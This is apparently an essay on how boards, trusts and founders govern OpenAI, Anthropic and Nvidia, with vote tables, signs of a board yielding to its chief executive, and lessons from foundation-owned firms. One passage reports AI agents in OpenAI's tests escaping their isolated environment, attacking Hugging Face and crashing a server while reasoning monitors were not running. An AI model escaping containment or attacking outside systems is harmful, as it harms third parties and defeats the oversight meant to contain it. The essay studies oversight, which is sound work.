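Some reports say that dismissing OpenAI's chief executive now requires the votes of two-thirds of the directors who are not employees. This rule is plausible but unconfirmed. Not For Private Gain does not include it in its list of the attorneys general's conditions, and it is easy to confuse with the shareholders' two-thirds vote on directors, which is in the certificate.

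If the rule exists, its effect depends on the number of outside directors and on whether Altman would otherwise vote. With seven outside directors, two-thirds means five votes, one more than a simple majority. But if Altman also votes, and votes for himself, a simple majority of the eight directors already requires five outside votes.

| Outside directors | Simple majority, Altman not voting | Simple majority, Altman voting | Two-thirds of outside directors |
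| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

Requiring five votes instead of four can make dismissal much less likely when opinion is close. If each of seven outside directors independently has a 60% chance of favouring dismissal, the chance of at least four votes is 71% and the chance of at least five is 42%. But the rule would not have prevented Altman's dismissal in 2023, because all three outside directors voted against him.

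### Who decides whether OpenAI releases a model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for deciding when a model is safe enough. A staff group called the Safety Advisory Group assesses the model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or his stand-in then decides, and that decision stands unless the board's Safety and Security Committee vetoes it.

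Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays and had held up other releases by asking for more data. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is the best public evidence that a shared body at an AI company can refuse its chief executive and make the refusal hold. However, OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed or for how long, so it is hard to tell how much the delays mattered to Altman.

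Between May and July of that year, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the company's decisions during the incident. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to one of its evaluations but advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI learned that its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face disclosed it.

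All this happened before any release, so the committee's best-known power did not apply. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models and could have demanded better safeguards, but only if somebody had told it about the earlier escapes, since part-time directors may notice very little on their own. OpenAI has not said whether anybody told it.

The critics found no sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help with oversight, although the company must supply the staff the Foundation reasonably needs at no charge. The Foundation had no chief executive either. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". That description is odd because the Foundation can halt any release, but it may be how the directors see the Foundation.

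OpenAI's written policies have also become less of a constraint. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European law. Violating this framework can bring penalties in California, but it is weaker than the older Preparedness Framework. It omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger, gives the Safety Advisory Group no comparable role, and mostly covers models that OpenAI has released. The Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, does not mention the committee's power to stop a release. OpenAI had promised to add safeguards for the critical level before any model reached it, but it classed its Astra model as critical in cybersecurity before adding them.

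Not For Private Gain opposes the restructuring but calls the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal. It credits OpenAI with pausing some work on Astra and the committee with using its powers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has promised to watch the company closely, and his office and Delaware's can go to court if the Foundation's directors neglect their duties. No other AI company's directors have state officials watching whether they put safety before profit. But the attorneys general are unlikely to hear about a bad decision until well after it is made.

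### How Anthropic's trust gained a majority and then lost it

Anthropic created Class T shares in 2023 and gave them to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The shares let the trust elect a growing number of directors, with a majority promised by 2027. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

The table shows how the board's seats divided as the trust filled its places, assuming the tie-breaking rule in the September 2026 charter applied throughout.

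| From | Trust's directors | Other directors | If the two groups disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | 1 | 3 | The other directors would win |
| May 2025 | 2 | 3 | The other directors would win |
| Early 2026 | 3 | 3 | The chief executive would break the tie |
| April 2026 | 4 | 3 | The trust's directors would win |
| May 2026 | 3 | 3 | The chief executive would break the tie |

The trust's appointees became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, asked whether the trust now really elected most of the board and answered "Kinda". His caution was justified, because Jay Kreps, the first director the trust had chosen, resigned the following month.

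The trust had not replaced Kreps by 7 October. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a blog post published that day, the charter then in force gave the board seven seats, one of them empty, and let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For at least four months, then, the trust was entitled to fill a majority of the seats, but its appointees made up only half of the sitting directors. If they had voted against the other half, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could have decided the outcome, barring a conflict of interest.

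Directors do not usually vote in blocs, and there is no evidence that such a split occurred. But the trust itself caused the gap, which shows how an oversight body can lose influence without anyone taking it away. Anthropic's prospectus describes the trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, a count that includes empty seats. Loops expected the company to amend its charter again just before the listing, so the tie-breaking rule may not have lasted beyond November.

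Of the trust's five original trustees from 2023, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained in late October 2026. The other trustees then were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was vacant. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four made a career in AI safety, whereas Christiano, who left in 2024, had. This may not matter much if the trustees mostly judge directors by their general competence and integrity, but it matters more if a director asks them whether the company is taking an unreasonable risk with a particular model.

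### What the trust can and cannot do

The trust cannot dismiss Amodei itself. It can elect and remove its own directors, who can vote to dismiss him, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. If all seven seats were filled and the other three directors backed him, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote for dismissal. If one of those four seats were empty, the vote would tie three to three and the motion would fail, even though Amodei's conflict of interest would bar him from using a casting vote.

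If one of its directors refused to act, the trust could replace that person and try again, but it would need to be fairly sure of its case and willing to have a very public quarrel. The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter's reading of the prospectus. Trustees do not approve releases, and they influence the company mostly by choosing directors and giving advice.

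Anthropic must notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This gives the trustees time to have their directors object. The board also has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its two members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and both owed their seats to the trust. But Kevin Frazier pointed out that the prospectus does not explicitly require the company to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model, so a director who wanted to stop a release would first have to establish that the board had the authority to decide.

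The trustees may have no financial interest in Anthropic, but the directors they choose can. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Liddell planned to buy about $3m of shares in the listing, and that a charitable fund set up by Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder and Anthropic's lead independent director, expressed interest in buying up to $300m. Hastings could not keep the fund's gains himself. Shareholders normally like directors to buy stock, but these directors also have to put safety ahead of profit when the two conflict.

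### Who can end the trust

The designers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust let stockholders overrule the trustees by supermajority. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust as a modest experiment. The required supermajority grows over time because the designers expected the company to gain experience and its technology to become more dangerous, so they thought the commitment should become harder to undo.

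Critics objected that outsiders could not judge how strong this commitment was. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that Anthropic had not published the thresholds for abolishing the trust. The trust would be quite secure if abolishing it took 90% of stockholders, but if a few large investors could do it together, the trustees would have to consider those investors' wishes before every appointment.

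The charter itself gave other shareholders no way to overrule the trust. Loops found that converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent, and concluded that any power to end it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Delaware law also limits other shareholders, because the board must propose any charter change, and holders of a class of shares normally vote separately on a change that harms that class's rights.

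Under the prospectus, employees other than the founders receive another new class of shares, Class E, which votes only on certain limited matters. If thezvi is right that these employees and the founders can together overrule the trustees, the power to do so has moved from investors, whom the designers wanted to protect, to the people who run the company and their employees.

Investors, however, can no longer easily end the trust against the founders' wishes, because no supermajority of general votes can form without the founders. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of general votes, and each of the seven has about 1.6% more through ordinary shares after the listing, so together they cast about 61%.

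It is hard to predict whether Anthropic's employees would act as a check on the founders. Many joined because of the company's stated concern for safety, so they might defend the trust. But in a dispute, most would probably side with the founders, whom they work with every day, over trustees they have hardly met. At OpenAI, almost the whole staff backed the chief executive against an outside board within three days, and they had much less stock at stake than Anthropic's employees do now.

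### Seven founders and one chief executive

Once Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the Founder LLC, which holds the special share, could decide almost any shareholder vote and elect every director the trust does not choose. Each continuing founder has one vote in the LLC, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four can direct the special share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

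Dario Amodei has much less control over Anthropic than Elon Musk has over SpaceX or Mark Zuckerberg has over Meta. He has one of seven votes in the LLC, one seat on the board, and shares that carry about 1.6% of general votes. To pass something the others in the LLC opposed, he would need to persuade three of them. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the special share's votes are split in the same proportion as the ordinary shareholders' votes, so the ordinary shareholders decide the result. This gives the founders a strong reason to settle their differences privately.

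The seven are not fully independent of one another. Dario Amodei's sister Daniela is president and chairs the board, and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah all have senior jobs in the company he runs. The phrase "continuing founder" also suggests that a founder who leaves Anthropic loses the vote. If so, a chief executive who could push out a co-founder could change who votes in the LLC. There is no evidence that Amodei has tried. The co-founders are also less financially dependent on their jobs than most subordinates, since each owns more than 230 million shares.

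Popular AI accepts the usual argument that founder control protects long-term research, but objects that it lets a handful of people decide how a widely used AI system behaves. People who admire the founders' judgement may not mind, but the structure also has to work when that judgement is wrong. The four trust directors would then be the main check on the founders inside the company, and the founders may be able to remove the trust itself if the employees agree.

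### What happens as founders leave

When one of the founders leaves, the remaining founders share the full 50.1%. The table shows how often the Amodei siblings would get what they wanted if they always voted together and each of the other founders was equally likely to vote either way.

| Founders in the LLC | Votes needed | Others the siblings must win over | Chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
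| 7 | 4 | 2 of 5 | 81% |
| 6 | 4 | 2 of 4 | 69% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 of 3 | 88% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 of 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 2 | None | 100% |

The siblings have less power when the number of founders is even, because a tie goes to the ordinary shareholders. Once only three founders remain, two people can direct a majority of the votes at a company that expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion, without having amended a rule or outvoted a colleague. The siblings are the most obvious pair, but any two founders who agree could do the same.

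If one more founder left, the founders would soon lose control. Lichtenberg reports that the special share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust would keep its majority of the board, and public shareholders would elect the rest. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

The board would also switch to staggered three-year terms, according to KSL, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. This makes hostile takeovers difficult. It would also slow down shareholders who wanted a more or less cautious board. On a board of seven with three seats open to them, they might fill about one a year, and their choices would still be in the minority after three years.

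## Which signs show the shift early

Anyone can read Anthropic's charter and work out what will happen when its founders leave. Shifts that develop through habit are harder to foresee, because no document records when a board stops refusing its chief executive. Outsiders have to infer these shifts from the little that companies publish and from what later comes out in court.

The table lists seven signs that a board may be yielding.

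| Sign | What it looks like | Can outsiders see it? | Common false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Co-option | Most directors joined under the current chief executive | Yes, if the company announces appointments | Ordinary turnover, or an outside body chose them |
| Long service | The chief executive or the directors have served well over a decade | Yes | A veteran director who predates the chief executive |
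| No dissent | Years of unanimous votes | Rarely | Directors argue first and then vote together |
| Filtered information | Directors hear bad news only from the chief executive, or from the press | Usually only after a crisis or a lawsuit | A small company where the chief executive really does know most |
| Role in nominations | The chief executive or a close ally sits on the nominating committee | Yes, at listed companies | Another body fills most of the seats anyway |
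| Vacancies | A seat stays empty for months | Yes, if the company lists its directors | A careful search |
| Higher dismissal threshold | Dismissal takes more than a simple majority | Only if the rule is in a public document | A small board, where two-thirds can equal a majority |

Economists have tested three of the signs (co-option, long service and the executive's role in nominations) on large numbers of American companies. Boards with many co-opted directors, or with a chief executive who has served more than nine years, react less to poor share returns. These findings do not establish that such a board would ignore a dangerous model. The case for the other four signs rests mostly on reasoning and a few episodes.

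Several signs together are also less alarming than they look when they have a common cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one board in five has yielded to its chief executive, and that a sign appears at 80% of those boards and 40% of the rest. Seeing the sign implies a 33% chance that the board has yielded, and a second, equally strong and independent sign would raise that to 50%. But a chief executive who has served for 20 years will almost always have a co-opted board and probably some influence over nominations, so those two signs add little information beyond his tenure.

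### Co-option at OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia

Co-option is the easiest sign to calculate, since it needs only the dates when the chief executive and the directors started. Sam Altman became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019, and Dario Amodei has run Anthropic since 2021. The table excludes both men and lists OpenAI's directors as of September 2026 and Anthropic's as of early October, when one seat was empty.

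| Company | Director | Joined | Who made the appointment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Adam D'Angelo | 2018 | The board, before Altman was chief executive |
| OpenAI | Bret Taylor | November 2023 | Part of the deal that brought Altman back |
| OpenAI | Sue Desmond-Hellmann | March 2024 | The interim board, without Altman |
| OpenAI | Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | The interim board, without Altman |
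| OpenAI | Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | The board, with Altman a member |
| OpenAI | Zico Kolter (Foundation only) | August 2024 | The board, with Altman a member |
| OpenAI | Adebayo Ogunlesi | January 2025 | The board, with Altman a member |
| OpenAI | David Vélez | July 2026 | The Foundation's board, with Altman a member |
| OpenAI | Robin Vince | July 2026 | The Foundation's board, with Altman a member |
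| OpenAI | Paul Christiano (Foundation only) | September 2026 | The Foundation's board, with Altman a member |
| Anthropic | Daniela Amodei | Co-founder | The founders |
| Anthropic | Yasmin Razavi | 2023 | Investors |
| Anthropic | Reed Hastings | May 2025 | The trust |
| Anthropic | Chris Liddell | February 2026 | The trust |
| Anthropic | Vas Narasimhan | April 2026 | The trust |

Christiano attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, according to Stokel-Walker, so he does not count towards its total. Outsiders could work out that the trust had appointed Liddell without Anthropic saying so. The company announced in April 2026 that directors chosen by the trust were now a majority, which was true only if he was one of them.

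Nvidia's ten outside directors all joined the board under Jensen Huang. According to The Straits Times' *The Nvidia board members who reinstated Jensen Huang*, Harvey Jones, Tench Coxe and Mark Stevens joined in 1993, though Stevens was off the board from 2006 to 2008. Brooke Seawell followed in 1997, Dawn Hudson in 2013, Stephen Neal in 2019, John Dabiri and Aarti Shah in 2020, Melissa Lora in 2023 and Suzanne Nora Johnson in July 2026.

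Co-option nearly always rises with time, so a raw percentage needs a benchmark. Graham and colleagues' figures imply that about one in eight independent directors leaves each year. The last column shows the co-option this rate would produce if departures were random and boards stayed the same size.

| Board | Directors, without the chief executive | Joined after he took office | Co-option | Ordinary turnover would give |
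| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's company | 8 | 7 | 88% | 63% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 10 | 9 | 90% | 63% |
| Anthropic | 5 | 4 | 80% | 54% |
| Nvidia | 10 | 10 | 100% | 99% |

Nvidia's figure is the highest but the least informative, because nearly any board would be fully co-opted after 33 years under one person. OpenAI is well above its benchmark because it lost most of its board in the 2023 crisis. Anthropic is also well above its benchmark, because it added seats, and anyone who fills a new seat arrives after the chief executive.

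### Who does the appointing

At Anthropic, none of the four directors who count as co-opted formally owes their seat to Dario Amodei. The trust chose three, and Razavi, of the venture capital firm Spark Capital, apparently took the seat that the company created for investors in its 2023 funding round. If co-option meant "chosen by the chief executive", Anthropic's figure could be zero.

Since the listing, the founders' special share has carried a majority of the votes for every seat the trust does not fill. Razavi therefore needs the founders' support to stay on, whereas she previously needed the investors'. A table of joining dates would not show this change, because the listing did not alter any of them.

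The next sign is who chose the trustees. Anthropic's board picked the first five in 2023, after a year-long search. Trustees elect their own successors and only Neil "Buddy" Shah remains from that group, so the company selected one of the four trustees serving in late October 2026. Kevin Frazier, the Texas law scholar, still called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", according to Stokel-Walker.

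OpenAI's figure depends heavily on the definition. Only D'Angelo predates Altman, which gives 88% for the company's board. Desmond-Hellmann and Seligman joined on the day Altman returned as a director, so he had no vote on them. Counting only directors who arrived while he had a vote gives four of eight, or 50%. Both numbers are defensible, and someone who wanted to reassure or alarm the public could choose the one that suited them.

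The person who formally appoints a director may also not be the one who suggested them. *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (Advanced Television, 2025) reports that when the trust chose Hastings, the announcement included praise from both Shah and Daniela Amodei. The announcement would have read much the same whether the trustees had found him themselves or the company had suggested him. Huang similarly welcomed each new Nvidia director warmly, which is normal courtesy and not evidence of who suggested them.

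Rules on length of service can fail in the same way. Nada Kakabadse, a governance professor at Henley Business School, told the Associated Press that directors should serve at most eight years, according to The Korea Times. Five of Nvidia's ten directors had passed that limit. But at OpenAI the limit would have removed D'Angelo in 2026, the only director who predates Altman and the only one left who voted to dismiss him.

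### Empty seats

A vacancy helps whichever side loses fewer votes from it. Three empty seats at OpenAI in 2023 allowed four directors to dismiss Altman. At Anthropic, Jay Kreps's departure in May 2026 turned the trust's majority into a tie. An observer should therefore note whose seat is empty, how long it has been empty, and who has the right to fill it.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five places, which have apparently not all been filled at once since December 2023. When Ben Bernanke became the fourth trustee in July 2026, Anthropic said it would add a fifth, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. By October the trust again had two places to fill, and Christopher Stubbs took one, according to UA.News' *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*.

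The trust's vacancies may not be a sign of a shift in power, since few people are qualified, free of financial ties to the company and willing to do the job. The first search also took a year. But a body that is permanently short of members has fewer people to read the reports, and the trust has had to find new directors for Anthropic while also looking for new trustees.

### What anyone could have seen beforehand

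Nvidia's board showed several of these signs well before November 2026. *How Jensen Huang and 3 Nvidia Board Members Became Billionaires* (Contreras, 2025) described how the company's rising shares had enriched its longest-serving directors. Bloomberg put Coxe's fortune at $5.4bn, Stevens's at $9.3bn and Jones's stake at $1bn, while Seawell held almost $700m. Jones sat on the nominating committee, and he and Coxe both sat on the compensation committee.

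The board was shrinking too. It had 14 members, including Huang, when Lora joined (NVIDIA, 2023). By November 2026 it had 11, and the former astronaut Ellen Ochoa, who had joined just two years earlier, was no longer on it. The four directors who first joined in the 1990s had all stayed, so their share of the seats besides Huang's rose from four of 13 to four of ten.

This looks like an obvious warning only in hindsight. Nvidia's board had been fully co-opted for decades, during which the company became one of the most valuable in the world. Anyone who warned of a crisis in 2000, 2010 or 2020 would have waited a long time for one. Large shareholdings also normally count in a director's favour, because they give the director a reason to care how the company is run.

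The signs were also half wrong, because this fully co-opted board did at first let Huang resign. An observer who claimed afterwards that the reversal confirmed the warning would have had to explain away the resignation.

NDTV's *The Directors Who Put Jensen Huang Back In Charge Of Nvidia* reports that the recruiting firm James Drury Partners ranked Nvidia's governance 609th among more than 650 large American companies. More than 40 companies ranked lower, but fewer than 40 companies a year take back a departed chief executive within two weeks. A bad score may point to a weak board, but it is a poor guide to whether or when that weakness will matter.

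Co-option was a misleading sign at OpenAI. Of the five directors besides Altman in November 2023, only Helen Toner had joined after he became chief executive, so co-option was 20%, which suggested an unusually independent board. The board did dismiss him, but the staff and Microsoft decided what happened next. Outsiders knew that Microsoft supplied most of the computing power and that employees were about to sell shares, but a list of signs about boards would include neither fact.

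Outsiders could also see the vacancies, since the departures of three directors that year were public, but hardly anyone could have known whom the vacancies would favor. The filtering of information was hidden. Former director Shivon Zilis gave her sworn account of the board's concern about the ChatGPT release only in 2026, more than three years after the release. Ilya Sutskever's 52 pages are also now in the court record, but in October 2023 almost nobody outside the company had reason to suspect anything.

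A fairer test would be to record the signs at every large AI company now, state in advance what each reading predicts, and check in five years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia currently all have high co-option and at least one other sign each. If nearly every company shows such signs, they cannot be used to distinguish between companies.

### What an outside evaluator would need

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their directors' votes, their board minutes or a record of the chief executive's proposals that the board rejected. OpenAI has not published the resolution that sets out its safety committee's powers, and Anthropic had not published its trust agreement when it filed to go public. Neither company reports how long a serious incident takes to reach the directors.

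Listed companies must disclose somewhat more. American rules require a yearly statement to shareholders that names the members of the nominating committee and any director who missed more than a quarter of the meetings. The statement must also say who recommended each new nominee, such as the chief executive, an outside director or a search firm. If a director resigns over a disagreement with the company, the company must report the dispute within days. Nvidia is already subject to these rules, and Anthropic will probably publish its first yearly statement in 2027. OpenAI doesn't have to publish one until it lists.

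Shareholders of a Delaware company can ask a court for board minutes if they have a proper reason, such as suspected wrongdoing. This helps in a scandal but is little use for spotting a gradual shift of power to executives.

Even full voting records could hide disagreement. Nvidia's directors were unanimous both when they accepted Huang's resignation and when they reinstated him later that month. Under Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's committee members disagreed with him about 30% of the time but formally dissented about 7.5% of the time. If seven directors each behaved this way, independently of one another, all seven would agree with only 8% of proposals, but 58% of the votes would be recorded as unanimous.

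An evaluator would learn more from proposals that the board refused, amended or delayed, and from whether those decisions held. To judge the flow of information, the evaluator could sample serious incidents from the company's own technical logs and find out when each one reached the directors. Even a small sample is informative. If only 70% of incidents normally reach the board within a week, the chance that all ten in a sample of ten would do so is under 3%.

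This requires access to the logs, the papers that directors received before each meeting, the bylaws and the trust agreements, as well as private interviews with current and former directors and the staff who test the models. For each director, the evaluator would want to know who first suggested the name as well as who approved it. Ellen Aprill, the tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that because many of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI's commercial board, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." No document is likely to reveal that kind of influence, but former directors might describe it.

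A company could publish most of the results without exposing trade secrets. It could report how many releases its safety committee delayed, for how long, and the median number of days before directors learned of an incident. The chief executive could still undermine the evaluation by choosing the evaluator or deciding which logs to hand over, so the directors would need to hire the evaluator themselves, and outsiders would need to know that they did.

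## What resists the shift, and at what cost

An evaluator can tell directors that their board is yielding to its chief executive, but the directors still need a way to stop it. Most protective measures remove one of the chief executive's powers, such as choosing members or controlling the flow of information, but they also tend to make the board slower, less expert or harder to correct when it is wrong.

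### Chairs, terms and outside appointments

Rotating the chair prevents any one chair from controlling the agenda for years. Switzerland's government has done this since 1848, but a company's chief executive does not rotate. If the chair changes every year, a chief executive who stays for eight years will deal with eight chairs, each new to the job, and may end up with more say over the agenda than before. Letting any two directors put an item on the agenda has a smaller drawback, because the board keeps an experienced chair who can no longer block a subject.

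Staggered terms stop a leader from replacing the whole board at once. If nine directors serve three-year terms and three seats come up each year, someone who controls every election needs two annual meetings to fill a majority of the seats, which gives the sitting directors about a year to object. But staggering equally protects a board that has already yielded to the leader, because shareholders who want to replace it face the same wait. A director who hopes for another term also has a reason to please whoever grants it. A single long term removes that reason, but the company then loses directors just as they know it best.

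Having outsiders appoint an oversight body's members removes executives' most important means of dominating it. The Carlsberg Foundation, a non-profit that has controlled the Danish brewer since 1882, is an extreme case, because the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints its entire board. A brewery manager who wanted friendlier overseers would have to persuade the academy. The drawback is that an academy may know little about brewing. Anthropic's trustees elect their own successors, so outsiders have less influence over them, and OpenAI's Foundation shares most of its directors with the company it supervises.

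### What happens when a committee is split

Chile's junta showed that a unanimity rule can stop a strong leader from making laws alone, but such a rule can also stop everyone else from making them. In the old Polish–Lithuanian parliament, one deputy could block all the legislation of a session, and foreign powers could cheaply pay a deputy to object. Under Augustus III, who reigned from 1733 to 1763, only one session passed any laws. A veto therefore does less damage if it covers only a few named decisions, such as releasing a model or changing the oversight body's own powers.

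A lot depends on what happens if the committee does nothing. A release goes ahead if the committee only has a right to halt it, but waits if it needs the committee's approval.

Suppose a safety committee has four members, and each independently has a 60% chance of wanting to delay a dangerous model. If halting a release takes three votes, the committee stops it 48% of the time. If approving a release takes three votes, a two–two split also stops it, and the figure rises to 82%. The approval rule also delays more safe models, though still few in this example. If each member has a 10% chance of wrongly wanting to delay a safe model, the approval rule delays about 5% of safe models, compared with 0.4% under the halting rule.

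A tied vote is harmless when waiting is the safer choice, so approval rules suit releases and not emergency shutdowns.

It isn't clear whether safety decisions at OpenAI need the committee's approval or whether the committee can only overrule them. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive's decision stands unless the committee overrules it. Not For Private Gain points out that the restructuring agreements promised the committee a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions count as safety and security.

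### Staff, money and a line to employees

A committee without its own staff has to rely on what the executives tell it. OpenAI must supply the Foundation with people and resources under an agreement it has not published. Directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards must take yearly training on their duties to each, given by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. It is not publicly known whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyer.

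A foundation whose stake is worth well over $100bn could easily afford ten specialists at $1m a year each. The larger problem is friction, because specialists who report to the committee will ask researchers for data during the busiest weeks before a release, and researchers may become guarded with them. The specialists may also come to see things as the company does if they hope to work there later.

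Some countries let employees elect directors, which gives boards a direct link to staff. In 2025, four of the twelve directors at the drug company Novo Nordisk were elected by employees. Employees know things that outside directors never hear, but they also work for the chief executive. OpenAI's staff sided with its chief executive in 2023.

### Companies that foundations own

The longest record of outside control comes from industrial foundations, non-profits that hold a controlling stake in an ordinary business. A founder usually creates one late in life and gives it the company, and in Denmark the gift is irrevocable. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) estimated in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* that such foundations controlled a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies. The foundations' directors usually choose their own successors, receive fixed pay with no share options, and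 cannot be voted out by outsiders.

Earlier studies that Hansmann and Thomsen summarise found that the companies these foundations oversee were roughly as profitable as comparable companies with ordinary investors. This is some evidence against the objection that overseers who answer to nobody will do the job badly.

Foundation-owned companies also last longer. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) estimates that 30% of foundation-owned companies in Denmark survive beyond 40 years, compared with 10% of others. Part of the gap arises because founders give foundations companies that have already succeeded. If ordinary companies disappeared at a constant rate and 10% reached age 40, about 32% of those that reached 20 would reach 40. If founders typically handed over companies that were about 20 years old, this alone could produce the whole gap.

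A yearly comparison is less affected by this problem. After adjusting for size, profits and industry, Thomsen and colleagues found that the odds of a foundation-owned company disappearing in a given year were about 36% lower than for other companies. They found no clear difference between foundation-owned and family-owned companies, so a committed owner of any kind may be what helps a company last.

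Thomsen and colleagues found that in ordinary years foundation-owned companies lost about seven fewer senior managers a year per hundred companies than others did. After a loss-making year that gap closed, and more managers left foundation-owned companies than family-owned ones. Thomsen and colleagues suggest that owner-managers find it hard to replace themselves or their relatives. The larger rise in departures after losses at foundation-owned companies was not statistically significant among companies with at least 100 employees, and departures are not always dismissals. Still, a body with no shareholders above it seems able to replace managers who lose money.

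Hansmann and Thomsen also scored 110 Danish foundations on how far their rules put the directors in the position of an outside owner, and found that companies whose foundations scored higher performed better. These directors may avoid capture by the company's managers, or they may identify more strongly with the founder whose place they have taken. Hansmann and Thomsen think the second explanation accounts better for the companies' success, but their data cannot separate the two. In an earlier paper, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, they argued that distance between foundation and company helps only within limits.

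This record is encouraging for OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust, but trustees may learn that their AI company takes too much risk only after an accident, a serious disadvantage compared with a foundation that learns within a year that its brewery is losing money. Danish foundations also have a government supervisor and must publish annual reports. According to IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, enforcement by courts and regulators varies by country. The review *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023) likewise concludes that the model is financially sustainable but needs good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted".

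### Novo Nordisk's board in 2025

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls 77% of the votes at Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. In 2025 sales disappointed, and the company announced its chief executive would leave. The Foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, joined the company's board as an observer. According to the Foundation's *Lars Rebien Sørensen to join the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*, it planned to nominate him as a member in 2026 for two to three years. He had run the company from 2000 to 2016, according to Deccan Herald.

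On 21 October, Novo Nordisk's chair Helge Lund, its vice chair and five other independent directors said they would leave, after what Fortune (2025) called a boardroom dispute over the pace of change. Only the four employee-elected directors and the head of Novo Holdings, the Novo Nordisk Foundation's investment company, stayed (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Shareholders elected Sørensen as chair on 14 November, a result Asianet Newsable described as unsurprising given the Foundation's votes.

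One man now chaired both Novo Nordisk's board and the foundation that elects most of the board's members. According to Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk’s Board of Directors*, he told shareholders that his first task was to support the chief executive and management in their plans, and his second was to prepare the way for his successor.

The case can also be read more favourably. Critics expect self-appointing bodies to be passive, but this one acted quickly when its company was in trouble. Sørensen said he would stay for at most three years and look after all shareholders. He also gave up the chair of Novo Holdings (Novo Holdings, 2025), and the Foundation's own board had endorsed his move. None of the published accounts shows that he dominates that board.

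But the whole change took just 24 days, because directors' terms ran only until the next annual meeting and the Foundation had the votes. Replacing seven directors would have taken three annual meetings if a third of the eight shareholder-elected seats had come up each year and shareholders could not have removed anyone early. At OpenAI, Bret Taylor similarly chairs the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, although he has never run the company.

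### What outsiders can enforce

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can take OpenAI's overseers to court, are the strongest outside check on any AI company. Under their agreements, California's attorney general may hire experts at the non-profit's expense, and OpenAI must publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission. But elected officials have other priorities and may take months to act, and these two have this power only because OpenAI began as a charity.

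Whistleblower protection makes it harder for a chief executive to control what directors learn from staff. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, forbids companies from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous internal channel and pass the reports to directors at least quarterly, and a chief executive cannot lawfully filter them. The law's scope is narrow, though, because a catastrophic danger is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1bn in damage. Most bad decisions look much less serious than that when an employee first notices them. Directors must also sort real warnings from grudges among the anonymous complaints.

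External auditors check a company's controls periodically, while embedded evaluators work inside it and can watch decisions as people make them. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident but published their findings in August 2026, after the damage was done. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI acknowledged that its systems for monitoring models' written reasoning had not run on the evaluations involved. An embedded evaluator might have noticed this in May or June.

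Both kinds of outsider need the company's permission to enter. An evaluator who publishes a harsh finding may not get a second contract. This is another reason for the board's safety committee to hire evaluators for a fixed period and receive their findings directly.

### The White House accord

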